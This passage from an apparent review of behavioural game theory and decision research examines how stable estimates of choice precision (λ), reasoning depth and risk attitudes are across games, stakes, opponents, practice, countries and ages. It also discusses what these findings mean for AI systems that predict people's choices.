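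This count is strict, because a single slip can make a student with a fixed level look inconsistent. Statistical classification has a similar problem. If everyone had a fixed level and a researcher identified it with 90% accuracy in each of five classes, only 59% of people would be assigned the same level in all five (0.9⁵), and the other 41% would appear to have changed.

Cooper and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which players make logit errors and some have a fixed level while others switch. In their published appendix, they estimate that 43.1% of students picked a new level for every game, while 46.2% picked a new level for each class of games and kept it within that class. Another 9.7% were always at level 1, about 1% always played at random, and nobody was always at level 2.

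The total share of switchers, 89%, is fairly robust. It ranges from 81% to 96% across the alternative models in the appendix, which change the assumed errors, the behaviour of level-0 players or the number of levels. The split between the two kinds of switcher is much less certain. When the model described level-0 play more flexibly, the share who switched from game to game fell from 43% to 16%, and the model fit the data considerably better. Cooper and colleagues give this version little weight because they think the extra flexibility captures switching within classes in a purely mechanical way.

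The estimate of λ depends on whether the model allows people to switch levels. When the model in the early draft kept everyone at one level, λ fell from 0.175 to 0.076, because every change of level then counted as an error. If one option is worth a euro more than another, people choose the better option 85% of the time under the higher value of λ and 68% under the lower. People's λ may also vary between games. In the appendix, a model in which each player's λ was drawn before each game from two values, 0.08 and 0.35, fit better than a model with a single value. Some of that improvement could come from lasting differences between people, because the model uses the same two values for everyone.

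In the draft, students who scored higher on a reasoning test used higher levels more often, but they were not significantly more likely to stick to one level.

Between the draft and the final paper, Cooper and colleagues changed their explanation for why people switch levels. The draft treats a person's level as another choice made partly at random, with higher levels more likely when those levels earn more. The published paper attributes the switching to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds, and argues that confusion, random choice and changing beliefs about opponents cannot easily account for it.

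In the ambiguity model, a player does not know whether the rival is at level 0 or level 1. Suppose the level-1 choice earns 10 against a level-0 rival and nothing against a level-1 rival, and the level-2 choice does the reverse. A player who commits to either choice may earn nothing, while a player who flips a coin can expect 5 against either rival. If the player values these expected earnings by their square root and thinks both kinds of rival equally likely, committing is worth 1.6 and the coin flip 2.2. The player therefore mixes the two levels on purpose. The model is less flexible than one that estimates how often people use each level, and it fits slightly worse.

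### Predicting the group

Few students kept the same level, but the group as a whole was predictable. In the draft, Cooper and colleagues fitted their models to four classes of games and used them to predict average choices in the fifth, the price-setting game.

| Own parameter | Rival's parameter | Actual average | Predicted, fixed levels only | Predicted, switching allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
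| 20 | 20 | 131.0 | 131.3 | 129.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 133.3 | 133.2 | 133.2 |
| 80 | 20 | 157.2 | 161.6 | 161.3 |
| 80 | 80 | 164.1 | 163.0 | 164.7 |

The model with fixed levels misdescribes almost every student, but it predicts the averages about as well as the model with switching. To predict averages, it needs only the share of people at each level in a given game, even if those people change from game to game. The students' choices varied more than either model predicted.

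Success of this kind requires the distribution of levels to stay roughly the same, which it does not always do. Even within the Valencia experiment, the distribution was only roughly stable. The fit improved greatly when Cooper and colleagues let the distribution differ between the first three classes and the last two. The estimated share of random play among switchers was 48% in the first three classes and 6% in the last two. In the guessing games that the Ohio students played, the share at level 0 ranged from 1% in one game to 43% in another. Anyone who relies on group averages should therefore check that the new task resembles the old ones.

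### Risk aversion and precision in matching pennies

The best evidence for a stable parameter in games concerns risk aversion. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) added risk aversion to QRE by assuming that the utility of an amount of money x is $x^{1-r}$. When r is 0, only expected money matters, and when r is 0.5, utility is the square root of the amount. They estimated r together with the noise in choices, 1/λ, for three data sets.

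| Data | Risk aversion (r) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Three games run by Ochs | 0.42 | 100 |
| A new game with safe and risky options | 0.44 | 6.7 |
| Four games run by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber | 0.43 | 24 |

Risk aversion is almost identical in the three rows, while λ varies by a factor of 15. Hoelzemann and colleagues compared the 6.7 in the middle row with the 7.5 from their own experiment, which made λ look stable. A comparison with either of the other two rows would have made it look unstable.

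Different units probably explain a good part of the variation. Goeree and colleagues suspected differences in payoff scales, participants and procedures, and Ochs had paid his players in lottery tickets, which are hard to convert to money. If utility ran from 0 to 1 in all three rows of the table, a λ of 100 would mean nearly perfect play, and Ochs's row players would have chosen "up" about half the time whatever it paid. Instead, they chose it more often when it paid more. The table therefore doesn't show whether people's precision differed between the experiments.

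Comparisons within an experiment avoid most of this problem. A single pair of values for λ and r produced predictions close to average play in all four games in the last row, even though some payoffs differed fourfold between games. This is evidence of population stability for λ as well as r, at least among similar games.

The 68 people who played the new game also made ten choices between a safe and a risky lottery, with the same amounts of money as in the game. Their lottery choices gave an r of 0.31, somewhat below the 0.44 from the game. When Goeree and colleagues used the r and λ from the lotteries to predict play in the game, the predictions were close to the actual averages. This was a much better test of r than of λ. Column players chose the risky option only 35% of the time, but without risk aversion every version of QRE predicts at least 50%, however much noise there is. These are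 all estimates for groups, so individuals might still have ranked differently in the two tasks.

### Precision in learning tasks

Psychologists measure individuals' precision with learning tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options and learn from experience how well each one pays. They usually call the precision "inverse temperature" and the logit rule "softmax". The values in the rule are the person's current estimates, which the model updates after each result. With a learning rate of 0.3, a reward of 1 from an option valued at 0.5 raises its value by 0.3 × (1 − 0.5), to 0.65.

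Precision and the learning rate are hard to estimate separately from these tasks. After one surprising reward, a learning rate of 0.1 with a precision of 6 changes the next choice as much as a learning rate of 0.3 with a precision of 2, because the product is 0.6 in both cases. A long series of choices can distinguish these combinations, but with a short series the errors in both estimates are large.

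In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (2022), Maria Eckstein and colleagues gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in a single session. Noise in choices was the most consistent parameter across tasks. It changed with age in similar ways, and a person's noise in one task helped to predict their noise in another. The agreement was still well below what the researchers calculated for a perfectly consistent parameter, and learning rates did not carry over between tasks at all. Some of the agreement in noise may reflect the difference between children and adults.

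Studies that test the same people twice, weeks apart, have had mixed results. In *Test-retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (2023), Jessica Schaaf and colleagues retested people after five weeks. Their measure of agreement is 1 when everyone gets the same estimate both times and about 0 when the two estimates are unrelated. Across the parameters of several learning models, it ranged from almost 0 to about 0.5 in a task with 69 people and from almost 0 to about 0.7 in a task with 47. Their simulations showed that the method could have detected high stability, which suggests that the people themselves changed. Anahit Mkrtchian and colleagues (2023) found more stability when they tested 50 people two weeks apart. Reliability was fair for sensitivity to rewards and punishments, which plays the role of precision in their model, and good for learning rates.

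### How much measurement error can explain

Error in either of two estimates lowers the correlation between them, so a low correlation does not prove that people changed. Suppose a person with a precision of 1 makes 20 choices between options that differ by 1. The person will choose the better option 73% of the time on average, but the share in any 20 choices will typically be up to 10 percentage points higher or lower. A researcher would therefore typically estimate a precision between about 0.5 and 1.6. With 200 choices, the typical range shrinks to 0.85 to 1.16.

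The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in people's estimates that comes from real differences between them. If true precision has a standard deviation of 0.5 in a group and estimating it from 20 choices adds error with a standard deviation of about 0.5, the reliability is about 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Two such measurements of the same people would correlate at about 0.5 even if nobody's precision had changed. With 200 choices per measurement, the correlation would be about 0.9.

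The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{true}}=\frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_A\times\text{reliability}_B}}$$

Correcting a correlation for measurement error estimates what it would be if both measurements were perfect. If precision in two tasks correlates at 0.3 and each measure has a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Researchers often estimate reliability by retesting people weeks later, but this counts any real change in the meantime as measurement error and makes the corrected correlation too high. An AI system that has seen 20 of a person's choices has only a noisy measurement, so the uncorrected 0.3 better indicates how well it can predict that person's precision in the other task.

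For levels, a rough version of the calculation replaces the correlation with agreement beyond chance. This is (57.6 − 26.3) / (100 − 26.3) = 0.42 between two undercutting games and 0.05 between two guessing games. Combining several games makes the estimates more reliable, and the usual formula gives about 0.75 for four undercutting games and 0.25 for six guessing games. If levels were perfectly stable, agreement between the two families would then be about √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.43. The actual figure was −0.03, though with 116 students, chance could plausibly have shifted it by about 0.2. Measurement error could therefore hide a weak or moderate link between the families, but probably not a strong one. This calculation favors the stability view because it treats every change of level within a family as measurement error.

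Estimating each level from several games would also make levels look more stable if the instability were mostly noise. Georganas and colleagues found that when they used eight games per estimate, the rankings of the players whom Costa-Gomes and Crawford had trained became almost as stable as those in the undercutting games. For the Ohio students, using up to three guessing games per estimate made no difference.

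In the Valencia experiment, errors explain much of the apparent switching within a class of games but little of the switching between classes. Within a class, 22% of students kept one level by the strict count, which makes no allowance for errors, and 57% did by the model with errors. Across all the classes, the share rises only from almost zero to 11%.

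## Experiments that change stakes, opponents and practice

Estimates of λ or of a person's level usually come from students who are new to a game, play for a few dollars and face other students. They might play the same game differently with more money at stake, different opponents or more practice. An AI system would often deal with people under such conditions.

### What should happen when payoffs grow

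If λ is constant per dollar, rather than only relative to the range of payoffs, larger payoffs should make people more accurate. Someone who picks the better of two options 73% of the time should pick it 95% of the time if all payoffs triple, and almost always if they increase tenfold.

If all payoffs in a game rise and the rationality parameter λ stays the same, both players become more accurate, so play should move towards the Nash equilibrium. In one version of matching pennies, the row player wins 9 if he chooses "up" and the column player chooses "left", and 1 if they choose "down" and "right". The column player wins 1 in the other two cases. In the Nash equilibrium, "up" has a probability of 50% and "left" 10%. In the logit equilibrium with a λ of 1, the probabilities are 89% and 31%. If all payoffs quadruple and λ stays at 1, they fall to 74% and 13%.

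Standard level-k and cognitive hierarchy models predict that raising the stakes does not change players' choices, because multiplying all payoffs by the same number does not change any best reply. A level-2 player makes the same choice for $1 as for $1,000. If the model also includes logit errors with a constant λ, it predicts that players make fewer errors at higher stakes but stay at the same level.

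McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) tested the QRE prediction using four matching-pennies games in which some payoffs were four times as large as in others, and found only weak support for it. Friedman (2019) proposed a model that fits the known effects of payoff size better than QRE. In this model, people always give the best reply to their beliefs, but their beliefs vary randomly around the truth. Multiplying the payoffs changes neither the beliefs nor the best replies, so play stays the same.

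The weak effect does not rule out a constant λ, because money may have diminishing value. Goeree and colleagues described play in all four games fairly well with one λ once they allowed for risk aversion. With the utility curve they estimated, four times as much money has only about 2.2 times the utility, so a constant λ predicts a smaller effect, and fourfold changes may be too small to distinguish the theories.

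### Forty times the money

Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2026), in *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, changed the stakes by much more. They recruited 834 people in the United States online in January 2020 and repeated the experiment with 880 more in January 2026. Each person made one paid choice in one game, after two unpaid practice games without feedback. Each point earned raised the chance of receiving a prize instead of $2 by one percentage point. The prize was $2.50 in one group and $22 in the other, so a point was worth an average of half a cent in the first group and 20 cents in the second.

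Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves also varied the opponent's prize separately from the player's own. Some players playing for $22 faced opponents who were playing for $2.50 against each other. These opponents' choices did not depend on the player's prize, so comparing players who had different prizes but faced the same opponents isolates the effect of a player's own stakes.

The two games had four options each. In the simpler game, two options are "dominated", meaning that some other option pays more whatever the opponent does. A level-1 player picks one of the remaining two, and a level-2 player picks the other, which is also the Nash equilibrium choice. The more complex game has only one dominated option, and a player needs three steps to reach the equilibrium choice. The table shows the choices of people whose opponents had the small prize.

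| Choice | Simpler game, $2.50 | Simpler game, $22 | Complex game, $2.50 | Complex game, $22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated | 28% | 15% | 11% | 6% |
| Level 1 | 40% | 35% | 43% | 37% |
| Level 2 | 32% | 50% | 32% | 43% |
| Level 3 | – | – | 14% | 14% |

The larger prize clearly moved people up to level 2, which contradicts the standard level-k prediction, but it did not move more people to level 3. When Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves included the people whose opponents had the large prize, they found that raising a person's own prize reduced dominated choices by 13 percentage points in the simpler game and 5 in the complex one. The 5-point reduction comes mostly from the 2020 participants, for whom it was 9 points. It was about 2 points in 2026, when fewer people chose the dominated option even for the small prize.

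Participants also stated how likely they thought each of their opponent's choices was. With the small prize, they gave the best reply to their stated beliefs 40% to 50% of the time, and with the large prize 60% to 70%. The logit rule predicts this kind of improvement. But the beliefs also changed, even though the opponents were the same. People with the large prize thought their opponents were less likely to make dominated choices, by 8 points in the simpler game and 2 in the complex one. They also took over 40% longer to decide. A larger prize therefore seems to make people think more about the game as well as choose more carefully given their beliefs.

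The opponent's prize had much weaker effects. People expected slightly fewer dominated choices from opponents with the large prize, but their own choices did not change significantly. They also underestimated these opponents. When both players played the simpler game for $22, 57% made the equilibrium choice, but on average people thought there was a 34% chance that their opponent would.

### How much λ changed

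Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves fitted the logit rule once using people's stated beliefs and once using the opponents' actual choices. λ was higher with the larger prize in both fits. The average squared error was more than 40% lower in the fit that used stated beliefs.

If an AI system applies an estimate from small stakes to large ones, the size of the increase matters more than its direction. The choices in the table above allow a rough calculation of that size, because everyone in the table faced opponents with the small prize. The values below come from fitting the logit rule to each column, taking those opponents' actual choices as given.

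| | λ per point, $2.50 | λ per point, $22 | λ per dollar, $2.50 | λ per dollar, $22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler game | 0.032 | 0.066 | 6.4 | 0.33 |
| Complex game | 0.042 | 0.068 | 8.4 | 0.34 |

When a point became worth 40 times as much, λ per point rose by a factor of only 2.0 in the simpler game and 1.6 in the complex one, so λ per dollar fell by about 95%. If λ per dollar had stayed constant, almost everyone with the $22 prize would have picked the option that paid best against the actual opponents. If λ per point had stayed constant, 32% would have picked it in both games. The actual shares were 50% in the simpler game and 43% in the complex one. Neither measure is stable, but λ per point is much closer to constant.

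These values come from the worse-fitting version of the logit rule, and in the complex game the best option was not even the most popular one at low stakes, so the exact factors are unreliable. But the gap between a factor of 2 and a factor of 40 is too large for this to matter much. The diminishing value of money does not remove the gap either. With the utility curve that Goeree and colleagues estimated, a point would still be worth at least eight times as much with the larger prize.

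Two stake levels are too few to find a general rule for how λ grows with money. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves also warn against extending their results to extreme stakes, since people sometimes perform worse on memory and reasoning tasks when rewards are very large.

### Harder thinking and familiar errors

Well-known errors persist even when the stakes exceed a month's income. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on problems that have a correct answer and involve no opponent. Some students could earn a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) for a correct answer, and others 13,000 shillings ($130). The median student's monthly income was 12,000 shillings.

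Enke and colleagues asked one set of questions that had a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. Another set tested whether people consider how rare a disease is when they interpret a positive test. In a card puzzle, people had to decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. The disease problems and the card puzzle each had an abstract and a more intuitive form.

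| Task | Correct with $1.30 bonus | Correct with $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Tempting wrong answers | 38% | 48% |
| Rare events, in percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Rare events, in numbers of people with a diagram | 25% | 33% |
| Card puzzle, numbers and colours | 19% | 14% |
| Card puzzle, legal drinking age | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement on the tempting questions is statistically significant. In another task, people estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant random number, and the number influenced their estimates about equally at both bonus levels. The experiment was large enough to rule out improvements of more than 4 points in the abstract versions of the disease and card problems, but not improvements of 14 to 18 points in the intuitive versions.

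The students tried harder for the larger bonus, spending 39% more time on each question, which is close to the increase that Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves found. But the extra time seems to have helped little. Among students with the same bonus, an additional minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Enke and colleagues think that these problems require the right way of looking at them, which effort does not easily produce. A person who doubts the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball question can check it by adding up the prices, but checking an answer about a rare disease requires knowing how to combine the probabilities.

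The results are very far from what a constant λ per dollar implies. With that λ, someone choosing between two answers who is right 51% of the time should be right 98% of the time when the bonus is a hundred times larger. The errors also don't fit the logit rule. If λ is positive and the rule uses the true payoffs, no wrong answer can be more common than the right one. But across all bonus levels, about 50% of answers to the tempting questions were the tempting wrong number and only 39% were correct.

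The extra effort and the persistent errors are compatible if the logit rule is applied to what people believe an option is worth, rather than its actual worth. Someone convinced that the ball costs 10 shillings will give that answer more reliably as their precision rises. Effort can make people act more consistently on their view of a problem without correcting that view. The results of the complex game fit this explanation fairly well, since higher stakes made people more likely to give the best reply to their own beliefs but no more likely to reach level 3.

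A system that learns what people want from their choices can go wrong if it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when a decision is important. It will then treat a mistake that persists at high stakes as strong evidence of what they want.

### Thinking until another step costs too much

Level-k models usually take a person's level as given. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014), the level depends on the stakes. People in the model take another step of reasoning as long as it is worth the mental effort. The effort depends on the person and the type of game, and the value of the step depends on the payoffs. Alaoui and Penta claim only that people behave as if they made this calculation, not that they make it consciously.

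In their main example, two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of at least 20 tokens, and if both name the same number, each gets 10 extra. Someone who ignores the other player names 20. One step of reasoning leads to 19, two steps to 18, and so on down to 11.

The value of a step could be, for example, the most a player might gain by changing their current choice. For the first few steps, this is about 20 tokens if the bonus is 20 and about 80 if it is 80. Suppose a player's first step takes effort worth 10 tokens to them, the second 15, the third 30 and every later one 5. With the smaller bonus, the player stops after two steps and never finds out that the later steps are easy. With the larger bonus, the player takes the third step, sees the pattern and continues to 11. Raising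 the stakes gradually can therefore have no effect for a while and then a large one.

The number of reasoning steps a person can take is only an upper limit on their level. Their choice also depends on how many steps they expect the other player to take. If a player could take four steps but expects the opponent to take only one, their best reply is the level-2 choice.

| Player's own limit | Steps expected from the opponent | Number named |
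|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 18 |
| 4 | 3 or more | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 3 or more | 18 |

A researcher who sees someone name 18 cannot tell which of three rows of the table applies. In this model, people play at their own limit only if they think the opponent can reason nearly as far as they can, or further. A person with a limit of 2 cannot imagine an opponent who takes more than one step, so they name 18 against anyone they expect to take at least one step and 19 against anyone they expect to take none.

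Alaoui and Penta tested the model with a version of this game. They divided participants into two groups, either by field of study or by test score, and varied which group the opponent came from. In other treatments, participants played against the choices that members of the other group had made when playing each other. This changed what participants could assume about their opponents' beliefs. Another treatment increased the reward for reasoning correctly.

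People played at higher levels when the reward was larger and when they believed the opponent was more sophisticated. The opponent mattered more when the reward was small. The evidence on opponents is more informative than the evidence on rewards, because a larger bonus makes naming a slightly lower number more attractive relative to naming a high one, so QRE with a constant λ might also predict lower numbers. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves avoided this problem by changing the value of all points equally.

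Their data also contradict one version of Alaoui and Penta's model. One of the four options is dominated in the simpler game but is the level-1 choice in the complex game. The most a player could gain by switching away from it is 40 points in both games. If this maximum determines whether people think further, the option should be equally popular in both. When everyone had the large prize, 9% chose it in the simpler game and 30% in the complex one. The general idea that people weigh the effort of thinking further against the gain could still be right with a different measure of the gain.

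### The same person against different opponents

In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (2012), Agranov, Potamites, Schotter and Tergiman studied how beliefs about opponents affect play in the guessing game. Opponents' educational background, among other things, could influence these beliefs. According to Alaoui and Penta, the experiment established that a change in beliefs changes the average number of steps people take, even if the rules and the participants' abilities stay the same.

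Another way to test the model is to make reasoning harder. In *Essays on Strategic Sophistication*, Zhao (2021) had people play 18 guessing games of the kind Costa-Gomes and Crawford invented while holding something in memory. Everyone played some games with a light memory load and some with a heavy one, and Zhao controlled what they knew about their opponent's load. Comparing the same person's choices under different loads removes the effect of lasting differences in ability between people.

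People's levels changed systematically with these conditions. Alaoui and Penta's model predicted the direction of the changes when the player had more mental capacity available or the opponent had less. For a given memory load, people rarely played above the limit Zhao estimated for them. The level estimates for the Ohio students were very noisy in the same kind of games, so the levels of individual players are less certain than the general pattern.

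An observed level therefore reflects a person's beliefs about others as well as their own ability. This could help explain why levels carried over so poorly between games in the Ohio study. A student who expected others to find one type of game confusing and another easy would have played at different levels in the two, even if the student's own limit was the same in both. To measure the limit itself, an experimenter would have to convince people that they face a very capable opponent.

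The small effect of the opponent's prize in the experiment by Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves has two possible explanations. Many people may already have been playing at their own limit, so a more motivated opponent would not change their play. Or they may not have realised how much the money would change the opponent's play, as their stated beliefs suggest. A person's level would be more stable across opponents under the first explanation, because under the second it could change as people learn how others behave.

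A change of opponent may matter as much as a change of game when an AI system predicts how people will act. Someone who bids against a person one day and against software the next may reason to a different depth just because they expect the two opponents to think differently. A depth of reasoning estimated from the first auction would then be wrong for the second.

### Practice in one game

Estimates from Ochs's matching-pennies game give some support to McKelvey and Palfrey's idea that precision rises with experience. The λ fitted to the computed equilibria fell from 1.86 to 1.57 and then rose to 3.31 in rounds 33 to 48. The payoffs and the method were the same throughout, so units cannot explain the difference. These values imply that a column player chose an option worth half a point more 74%, 71% and 86% of the time.

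An estimate from the first 16 rounds would have been fairly accurate for the next 16 but much too low for the 16 after that. The two estimation methods gave opposite results for the last four rounds, so it is unclear whether the increase continued.

λ can rise because people become better at choosing, or merely because beginners learn what the others do, since QRE counts wrong beliefs as imprecision. The difference matters when the game or the opponents change. People who got better at working out which option pays more may keep that skill, but knowing how often a particular group plays "left" doesn't help elsewhere.

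Levels are also hard to interpret when a game is repeated, because they depend on the starting point from which steps are counted. Suppose the average guess in the two-thirds guessing game is 36.7, as in Nagel's first round, and from then on everyone guesses two thirds of the previous average. The guesses in the next three rounds are 24.5, 16.3 and 10.9. The players take exactly one step from the previous average each time, but their reasoning seems to get deeper every round if steps are counted from the original starting point of 50. This is consistent with Nagel's finding that depth measured from the previous average did not rise.

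People with higher cognitive ability approach the equilibrium faster. Gill and Prowse (2016) gave participants a 60-question test with visual patterns, split them into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, and had them play the guessing game for 10 rounds. Zhao reports that guesses converged to the equilibrium sooner in the high-scoring group.

This could happen without anyone's depth of reasoning increasing. If players take two steps from the previous average in every round instead of one, guesses fall from 36.7 to 16.3, 7.3 and 3.2. Faster convergence may therefore come from a constant difference in depth between the groups, a difference in how quickly they learn, or both. In any case, a single τ estimated from the first round would become less accurate over time, and sooner for the high-scoring group.

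People may also play differently with repetition even when they never see any results. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves limited everyone to one paid choice partly for this reason, citing Roberto Weber's 2003 work on the guessing game. The experiments in Ohio and Valencia withheld results, which prevents people from learning how others play but may not stop them from understanding the game better with repetition. Such learning could explain some of the changes of level in those experiments.

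### Whether practice carries over

The Ochs data and the 10-round guessing game cannot show whether practice in one game helps in another, because the players never switched to a new game. A proper test would give some people practice in one game and others none, then compare how both groups play a second game.

Friedman and Ward's experiment comes close to such a test for beliefs, because practice in one role of matching pennies changed how much reasoning people expected from others in a different game. The experiment does not show that practice made people better at reasoning or more precise.

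Because practice changes players' beliefs, it is harder to transfer an estimate from one game to another. An experienced player's level in a new game may differ from a beginner's because the old game left them with different expectations, which may or may not be right for the new one. An AI system that records only how many times a person has played could not determine whether to raise or lower its estimate.

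## Comparisons across countries, ages and education

Almost all the estimates of λ and of levels described so far come from people in the United States and Western Europe. An AI system used worldwide would apply these estimates to many people unlike those studied. Very few researchers have estimated λ with the same protocol in several countries, and even fewer have done so for levels. Researchers comparing countries have more often measured attitudes to risk, with noise estimated as a by-product, or the consistency of people's choices.

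### The same lotteries in 30 countries

*All over the map* (l'Haridon and Vieider, 2019) has the largest data set, covering 2,939 students in 30 countries. All the students were offered the same 28 paid lotteries and chose between each lottery and a series of sure amounts. A student who prefers a 50% chance of €20 to a sure €8, but prefers a sure €9 to the lottery, values the lottery at about €8.50.

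L'Haridon and Vieider fitted a model of attitudes to risk and treated the gap between its prediction and a student's valuation of a lottery as random error. They measured noise as the typical size of this error divided by the difference between the lottery's two prizes. Noise works roughly like 1/λ, so doubling it roughly halves the precision. The table converts the country estimates in the *Supplement to “All over the map”* (2019) into choices by male students. The last column shows the chance that a student picks the option worth €2 more by his own standards.

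| | Noise | Typical error for a lottery paying €20 or nothing | Picks the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least noisy country | 0.13 | €2.70 | 77% |
| United States (the baseline) | 0.16 | €3.10 | 74% |
| Noisiest country | 0.35 | €6.90 | 61% |

Precision varied by a factor of about 2.6 between countries. Noise was higher in countries with lower GDP per head, and the fitted relationship implies noise of about 0.23 in a country with a tenth of US GDP per head.

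Differences between groups of students within a country were much smaller. Noise was about 0.02 higher among students of the social sciences, humanities and arts than among economics students, and 0.01 higher among women than men. Students with better grades were slightly less noisy. But these characteristics left much of the variation between individuals unexplained. A student's country explained roughly 30% of the variation in noise, so knowing it would reduce the typical error in guessing that student's noise by only about a sixth.

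The noise estimate includes more than carelessness. L'Haridon and Vieider point out that it also includes any failure of their model to describe how people decide, and the model may fit better in some countries than in others. A country also looks noisier if its students differ more from each other, for much the same reason that a single λ misdescribed Anna and Ben. The order of the questions also affects the estimate. In a pilot with 330 students in Vietnam, estimated noise was lower when the questions came in a fixed order than in a random one, although attitudes to risk were the same.

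### Noise that looks like an attitude to risk

Suppose a person who pays no attention is asked to value a 50% chance of €20, and picks at random from a list of sure amounts. If the list runs from €0 to €20, the picks average €10, which is the gamble's expected value, so the person seems indifferent to risk. If the list stops at €10, the picks average €5, and the same person seems to dislike risk strongly. A system that learned preferences from the shorter list would mistake inattention for risk aversion.

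Andersson and Holm avoided this problem with a balanced set of choices and a model that lets noise vary from person to person. They found that cognitive ability was related to noise but not to attitudes to risk, which casts doubt on earlier studies that linked low ability to risk aversion. Age and education were also strongly related to noise.

The lists in the 30-country study covered the whole range of prizes, which removes the bias for 50–50 lotteries but not for others. Someone who values lotteries at their expected payoff but answers at random a quarter of the time will, on average, value a 10% chance of €20 at €4 instead of €2 and a 90% chance at €16 instead of €18, so they will seem to react too weakly to probabilities.

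L'Haridon and Vieider found this weak reaction to probabilities in every country they studied. People in poorer countries reacted even more weakly, and their answers were also noisier. The model assumes that errors average zero, so it would treat a tendency to answer near the middle of the list as a real attitude to probability. Some of the difference in attitudes between countries may therefore be noise, though the data don't show how much.

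### Learning from experience in 11 countries

*Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries* (Anllo, Bavard and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring λ itself. Its 561 participants chose repeatedly between pairs of symbols and learned from the results how many points each one tended to give. In some pairs, the better symbol gave 10 points 75% of the time and the worse one did so 25% of the time. In others, the chances were the same but the prize was 1 point.

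People picked the better symbol about 80% of the time whether the prize was large or small. The better symbol's expected advantage was 5 points with the large prize and 0.5 with the small one, so a logit rule based on the true payoffs gives a λ of about 0.28 and 2.8 per point, respectively. λ was the same for both when payoffs were measured as a share of the prize. Anllo and colleagues found no sign that this pattern differed between countries, although the overall share of correct choices did.

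The researchers then rearranged the symbols into new pairs and stopped showing results. One pair contained a 25% chance of 10 points, worth 2.5 on average, and a 75% chance of 1 point, worth 0.75. People chose the first lottery only 33% of the time overall, and less than half the time in every country. When the researchers described the same two lotteries in words and numbers, people chose the first about 60% of the time.

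Anllo and colleagues' explanation is that people had learned how good each symbol was compared with its original partner. The 75% chance of 1 point had been the better option in its pair, and the 25% chance of 10 points had been the worse option in its pair. Correcting λ for each country would not have helped, because the error was in the assumed values and was of the same kind in every country.

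Anllo and colleagues also fitted a separate precision to each person for the learning task and the described lotteries. When they excluded the 124 people who sometimes chose an obviously worse lottery, precision rose in both tasks. Laboratories with different rules for excluding inattentive people could therefore report different precision for identical populations.

### What a consistency index measures

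λ requires an assumption about what each option is worth to a person. Economists can avoid this by testing only whether a person's choices fit together. In Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), *Who Is (More) Rational?*, 1,182 Dutch adults divided points between two accounts 25 times, at varying exchange rates. Each account had an equal chance of being the one that paid out.

Suppose that in one round a person can have up to 100 points in the first account, up to 50 in the second, or a mix, and picks 20 and 40. In another round the limits are 50 and 100, and the same person picks 40 and 20. In the first round, 40 and 20 would have used only 80% of the budget (40/100 + 20/50), so the person could have had that combination plus extra points but chose 20 and 40 instead. In the second round, the person could have had 20 and 40 plus extra points but chose 40 and 20. If the person always prefers more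 points to fewer, no stable set of preferences can explain both choices.

The contradiction disappears if both budgets shrink by 20%, because each rejected combination would then have used up the whole budget. The person's score on the critical cost efficiency index is therefore 0.8. A score of 1 means that some utility function explains every choice.

This index differs from λ in several ways. A person who always puts everything in the first account scores 1, even when that account is the more expensive one and the choice is plainly bad. About 2.5% of the Dutch participants almost always put everything in one account. The score also depends on the number of rounds, since each new choice can contradict an earlier one but can't remove a contradiction. With a single round, even someone choosing at random would score 1. A low score may come from mistakes or from preferences that changed during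 the experiment. No general formula converts a score into a λ, so a system cannot put the score into the logit rule.

To detect consistent but bad choices, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each person's choices with the two accounts swapped. If someone favours the more expensive account, the copy contradicts their original choices. The average score fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

### Consistency by age, education and wealth

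In the Dutch data, older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower on consistency than young people. People with low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than those with high incomes, and the gap between low and high education was 2.6 points. Correcting for who chose to take part made almost no difference. These gaps are small compared with the 12 points by which the average person fell short of perfect consistency.

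The age gap may not result from ageing. The experiment took place once, so it compared people born in different decades, who had different schooling and may not have been equally used to moving a pointer along a line on a screen. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to find out whether their consistency declines.

Choi and colleagues found that a household had about 18% more wealth when the person in charge of its finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, after accounting for income, education and other characteristics. Also accounting for income from earlier years barely changed the relationship. This suggests that the score captures a fairly lasting trait, though a third factor could still affect both consistency and wealth.

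### Students in Tanzania and the United States

*The development gap in economic rationality of future elites* (Cappelen, Kariv and colleagues, 2023) used tests of this kind to compare elite students in the United States and Africa. An earlier version, *Is there a development gap in rationality?* (2014), identifies the African university as the University of Dar es Salaam and describes both groups as among the most able in their societies. Most students in both places made choices broadly consistent with some utility function. The American students scored substantially higher, but the gap was much smaller than on a standard test of cognitive ability.

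The researchers paid students for their decisions but not for their answers on the cognitive test, so part of the larger gap on that test could reflect differences in motivation or in practice with such tests. Anyone who used these test scores to guess how reliably the students choose would have overestimated the difference in reliability.

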